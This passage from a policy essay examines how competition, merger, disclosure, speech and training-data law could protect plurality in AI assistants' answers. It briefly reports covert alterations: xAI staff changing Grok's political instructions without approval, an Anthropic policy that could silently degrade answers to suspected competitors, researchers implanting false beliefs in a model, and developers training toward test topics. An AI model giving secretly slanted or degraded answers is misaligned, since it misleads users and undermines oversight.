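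The Android measure also leaves Google considerable control. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that rivals will need certification for five of the features, through a scheme Google runs. Some checks are reasonable, since an assistant with deep access to a phone could expose private messages. An independent certifier could make those checks without competing against the applicants.

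The search data may also strengthen the company that already leads the assistant market, since OpenAI may qualify for Google's data because ChatGPT searches the web. The Commission could address this by naming OpenAI a gatekeeper too, which would bring similar duties to share data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that this no longer looks far-fetched, although OpenAI would have to meet a heavier test than any it has faced so far.

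Brookings wants governments to act on bottlenecks in data, computing power and models before a dominant firm emerges. But a regulator that acts early may misjudge which company will win. The measures against Google are fairly safe, because they would give people more choice even if Gemini never became dominant.

### Reviewing mergers by attention share

Competition authorities look mainly at prices and at firms that sell to the same customers. Andrea Prat, who devised the index of media power, explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* why this approach can miss a threat to public debate. A television channel and a newspaper barely compete on price, so an authority may approve their merger even if many people get all their news from the two of them.

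Prat supports a second review for media mergers, which would start whenever the merged company's share of attention passed a threshold. Television, print and online sources would all count towards that share. Britain came close to doing this in 2017, when 21st Century Fox tried to buy the broadcaster Sky. The European Commission found no competition problem. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority then looked at attention and found that Sky had a share of about 6% and News Corp, which had the same controlling family as Fox, about 3%. It recommended allowing the deal only if Fox gave up Sky News, and Fox never completed the purchase.

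Prat uses a simple model of bribery to argue for having many media owners. Suppose a government wants to suppress a damaging story, and any outlet that published it alone would earn v. The government must pay each of n outlets at least v to keep quiet, for a total of at least n × v. If v is $10 million, silencing one outlet costs at least $10 million and silencing ten costs at least $100 million. Prat also cites evidence that senior leaders last about five years in office in countries with low newspaper concentration and more than ten where it is high. Causation could run either way, since a long-serving leader has time to bring the press under control.

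Owners of AI assistants probably gain less than newspapers do from revealing what a government wants hidden. A newspaper can sell a scoop, but few people would switch assistants to get a better answer about hospital waiting times, because they would first have to learn that their current assistant was wrong. A government could therefore pay the owners of several assistants quite little to withhold such information. Having more owners makes this harder, but the protection also depends on journalists who profit from exposing the truth.

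Applying Prat's review to an assistant requires deciding who gets credit for the attention its answers receive. Suppose a newspaper group with 9% of attention wants to buy an assistant with 8%, and the threshold for review is 15%. If all the time people spend on the assistant is credited to it, the merged company has 17% and is reviewed. If half of that time is credited to the publishers whose reporting the assistant summarises, the merged company has 13% and avoids review. Counting the full 8% seems safer, because the assistant's owner can change the summary whatever the publisher wrote. Prat urges caution about using attention shares where a hidden algorithm selects the content.

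The European Media Freedom Act, whose merger provisions took effect in August 2025, requires EU countries to assess how media mergers affect pluralism, separately from how they affect competition. It covers mergers that involve a media company or an online platform giving access to media content, but sets no threshold for share of attention. A merger between two AI developers might fall outside the act, because EU law treats ChatGPT as a search engine, not an online platform.

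Chatbots had around 1% of news attention in 2026, by the rough estimate given earlier, so a review based on news alone would seldom stop a merger of assistants today. Regulators would also need to survey where people look up facts. An assistant that grows without buying other companies would never trigger a merger review, so regulators would have to measure attention regularly and have some remedy other than blocking a deal.

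### Duties to disclose changes

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on the responsibilities of online services. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to assess and reduce risks, including those to elections, fundamental rights and public security. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Act also names media pluralism, so the assessment should cover which publishers ChatGPT cites. OpenAI must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group, is already using the same right of access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers from news sites.

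These duties address both the power to change a model and the lack of correction. Researchers who now have to test models through developer interfaces could ask for data on what the public sees. ChatGPT has 159.1 million search users in the EU, three and a half times the threshold of 45 million. But the Commission designated it as a search engine, and many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ordinary chat may count as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission disagrees, the Act might cover a false answer about the health minister when ChatGPT looked it up, but not when the answer came from the model's weights.

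The EU AI Act applies to the model itself and requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation current, show it to the EU's AI Office on request, and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, lists large-scale manipulation of beliefs among those risks and commits developers to keep old documentation for ten years. Neither the Act nor the code requires developers to tell the public when a model changes how it describes, for example, a government minister.

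American AI laws and proposals focus on danger. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, but its subject is catastrophic risk. The newsletter Transformer reported in December 2026 that three proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would each create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. None had become law by then. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice a secret change to a model. But the power to block dangerous models would not stop a model that poses no such danger and exaggerates the success of a health reform.

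A duty to disclose every change would bury the important ones, because companies adjust prompts and filters constantly. A regulator could instead set a measurable threshold. Suppose it published 400 topics and required a notice whenever the share of answers taking a particular position on any of them changed by five percentage points. Detecting that reliably takes about 4,400 answers per topic from each version, or

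400 × 4,400 = 1.76 million answers

At half a cent per reply, testing a new version would cost about $8,800, plus the cost of scoring the replies. A developer could easily afford this. The regulator would have to keep some topics secret so that developers could not train for them. Companies can reasonably object that publishing details of their filters could help people evade them, but they could give those details to an auditor in confidence.

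### Old versions and internal approval

Auditors also need the old version of a model to check a complaint that arrives late. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which costs about $500 a year to keep in ordinary cloud storage. Governments could adapt legal deposit, the rule in many countries that publishers must give certain libraries a copy of each book. An archive would hold the weights together with dated system prompts and filter settings, and courts or approved researchers could pay to run the archived models.

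Developers would worry that an archive of valuable weights would attract thieves, and some retired models may be unsafe to release. The developer could therefore keep the weights itself and give the archive only their digital fingerprint. This is safer, but the model is lost if the company goes bankrupt and deletes the file. For widely used models, storing an encrypted copy with a second custodian seems worth the extra risk.

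Requiring internal approval before a change takes effect makes it harder for one person to alter a model's answers. In 2025, according to xAI, individual employees twice changed Grok's instructions on political subjects without proper approval. A company could require two people from different departments to approve any change to political or factual instructions, and set up its software to block any prompt that lacks both approvals. An owner determined to slant the model could still appoint people who would approve the changes, but this would require more people to cooperate and would leave a record that a court could demand.

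News organisations have stronger safeguards of this kind. In the Sky case, the CMA considered the BBC less worrying than its size suggested because its funding and governance oblige it to be impartial. It also took into account that the channels ITN supplied with news were editorially separate from one another. An AI company could give a similarly independent team the final say over answers on politics, though no major law required this in 2026.

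### Whether a government may order an answer

In the United States, the First Amendment is the main limit on the government's power to change a model. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a state may not override a platform's choices about what to show in order to achieve its own idea of ideological balance. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), it held that officials may not use threats to make private companies suppress views the officials dislike.

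Both rulings would seem to stop a president from ordering ChatGPT to praise a health minister, if a model's answer counts as speech. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether choices that a company leaves to an AI tool express any human's views. In 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida judge declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. One good reply to these doubts is that a developer that writes a system prompt or picks training examples is making human choices about what to say. Another is that users have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it. The Supreme Court relied on that right in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a restriction on foreign propaganda sent by mail.

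A government has more freedom when it is the customer, because a buyer may specify what it wants. It can ask for a neutral model for its own staff, as the US order on "woke AI" does. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that the government could not use funding to control what recipients say outside the programme it pays for. By that reasoning, the government can probably set terms for its own version of a model, but it would find a contract that required changes to the public version much harder to defend.

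The First Amendment also protects owners. If a state cannot order xAI to make Grok neutral, Musk remains free to slant it. Disclosure rules may be vulnerable too. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social networks report how they handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A rule that required companies to publish the date and size of a change, but not to defend their views, would probably have a better chance in court.

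European law gives governments a more active role. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy* (2012) that formal access to the media is insufficient and that programmes should reflect the variety of opinions in society. That reasoning would support rules against a dominant AI assistant giving one-sided answers, but it would also involve officials in judging whether answers are balanced. The Digital Services Act lets the European Commission require the largest online services to act against a serious threat during a crisis, although each company chooses its own measures. A public register of government requests, published after a short delay where security requires it, would let outsiders see whether officials had used such powers to change an assistant's answers.

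These limits have gaps. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to take a new Anthropic model away from everyone, without compelling any speech. Canadians who lost access had little protection under the US Constitution.

### Whether the law should reach training

In *Epistemic Subordination*, Abiri and Towfigh (2026) argue that rules about a model's answers come too late. Developers train most models on internet text, which overrepresents the languages and assumptions of dominant cultures. Training compresses this text into weights that nobody can trace back to particular sources, so the majority's way of thinking becomes the default. According to Abiri and Towfigh, fine-tuning, system prompts and filters change a model's output but not the knowledge encoded in it.

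They conclude that existing law has nothing specific to act on. A court can strike down a bank's lending rule if it disadvantages a minority, but no single rule produces a model's bias. A minority-language school can choose its own library books, but it cannot afford to train a frontier model. On one benchmark they cite, the best models answered 80.7% of questions correctly in English and 57.0% in Yoruba. They want the law to cover how training data is chosen and how models are fine-tuned and designed. As an example of what is technically possible, they describe a system in which a general model draws on smaller ones, each trained on material that reflects a different community's knowledge and customs. This resembles the local aggregators that did better than a single global one in Acemoglu and colleagues' mathematical model.

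Their argument works best for biases that nobody chose and that rival models share, since switching assistants does not correct those. It is less convincing about deliberate manipulation. Grok's system prompt was an editorial decision that outsiders could identify. Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims that a model then used in its reasoning, so later training can change more than a model's surface behavior.

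A law about training data also creates a serious danger, because a government that decides what models learn from could shape every answer at once. Parliament could reduce the risk by regulating disclosure but not content. Developers would report which languages and kinds of source they used, and public money would pay for missing texts. The AI Act requires training summaries, which are a modest start, but Abiri and Towfigh point out that its requirement for representative data applies only to high-risk systems and concerns product safety.

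### Public and open models

A publicly funded model gives people another source of answers. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, which covers more than 1,000 languages. Singapore has funded the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages, and the US National Science Foundation supports open models at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI.

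People can keep a copy of Apertus, as they can of any open-weight model, and they can also investigate what its makers left out of the training data. If Apertus can't answer questions about a failed health reform, a researcher can check whether the training data omitted it, which is practically impossible with ChatGPT. Marciniak argues that competition policy needs public research capacity alongside it, so that universities can test claims about AI without depending on the companies they are testing.

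Such models are weaker than frontier models and have few users. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, add that even a good open model may mostly benefit companies with the capital to run it. But a weaker model can name a health minister or summarise a government report, especially with a good search tool. A public assistant could be useful as a second opinion even with a small market share, provided people know about it and it costs little to consult. Schools and libraries could offer one alongside commercial products.

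A public model also has an owner, which may be the government whose record people are asking about. Universities with some independence from ministers are better owners than a government department, and long-term funding would make it harder to punish them for an unwelcome answer. Publishing the weights would also help protect the model, because people could compare a new version with a copy that no minister can change.

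### Paying the people who find things out

Rival AI assistants cannot correct each other about hospital waiting times if nobody collects the figures. Vincent and colleagues point out that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero and few people can make a living by producing it. They propose that journalists, researchers and other producers bargain collectively with AI companies.

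Newspapers can have more bargaining power with an AI company when they negotiate as a group. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from an assistant that answers news questions, and any one of ten newspapers could supply enough reporting to sustain that income. If only one newspaper refuses a licence, the company loses nothing, so that newspaper cannot demand a price. If all ten refuse together, the company loses the $100 million, so they can bargain with it over how to divide that money. Real newspapers are not interchangeable, and a famous one can get a deal alone, but local papers are in much the same position as the ten.

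Competitors who set a price together normally risk breaking competition law, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to make exceptions for such groups. Higher fees could concentrate the market for models, because OpenAI can afford them more easily than a new company can. Fees that rise with a developer's revenue would avoid much of this problem and let universities train public models at little cost.

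Money alone won't sustain Wikipedia, since volunteers write it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, sells a fast feed of its articles to AI companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. But in 2025 the foundation reported that human visits had fallen by about 8% in a year, and every new editor starts out as a visitor. Prominent links in AI answers, like those the CMA now requires of Google, may do more to recruit editors than licence fees.

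### The conflict with safety

Some people who worry about dangerous AI would prefer fewer developers. A government can inspect three laboratories more thoroughly than thirty, and companies with fewer rivals have less reason to rush. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance per year of a lapse that lets somebody cause a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such lapse is

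1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is 5.9% for three developers and 33% for twenty. If a single lapse can harm everybody, the number of developers matters a great deal.

False answers work differently. Suppose n equally popular assistants each have a 2% chance of getting the waiting-time figures wrong. Each serves 1/n of the public, so the expected share of people who get a wrong answer is n × 2% × 1/n, or 2%, however many assistants there are. With one assistant, there is a 2% chance that every user gets the wrong answer. With twenty that err independently, some may well be wrong, but most people will have the right answer and can contradict the others. Having many developers can therefore be better for public knowledge even when having few is safer.

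In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski accepts that capable models could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but argues that private companies alone should not decide who may work on the most advanced models. He cites an Anthropic policy that could have made some answers worse, without telling users, when they seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski argues that safety depends on many people looking for errors, and proposes a well-funded research commons shared by universities and companies. He co-founded Perplexity, which competes with the largest labs, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome. His essay doesn't explain how the commons would prevent misuse of a dangerous model.

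Governments can reduce the conflict between safety and plurality by restricting dangerous capabilities instead of the number of companies. They could test the few models near the frontier for whether they help with weapons or cyberattacks, while still letting anyone publish or run a less capable model that answers questions about history and health policy. It will be hard to decide which models to restrict, because models that are safe on their own may become dangerous with extra training or tools. As the frontier advances, though, the models below it should become good enough for most factual questions, so the public would lose less from tight controls on the most capable models.

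Companies that want to slow down together face a separate antitrust problem. The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slower development. Similar public statements don't necessarily show an agreement, and under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the subscribers need more than parallel conduct. If they can show an agreement, good intentions may not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that they could ban competitive bidding because competition endangered the public.

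Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could let developers share test results and warnings but forbid them to discuss prices, customers or release dates. A limit on capabilities would be safer if a legislature set it, since a legislature could apply it to everyone and leave newcomers free to compete on how accurate and current their answers are.
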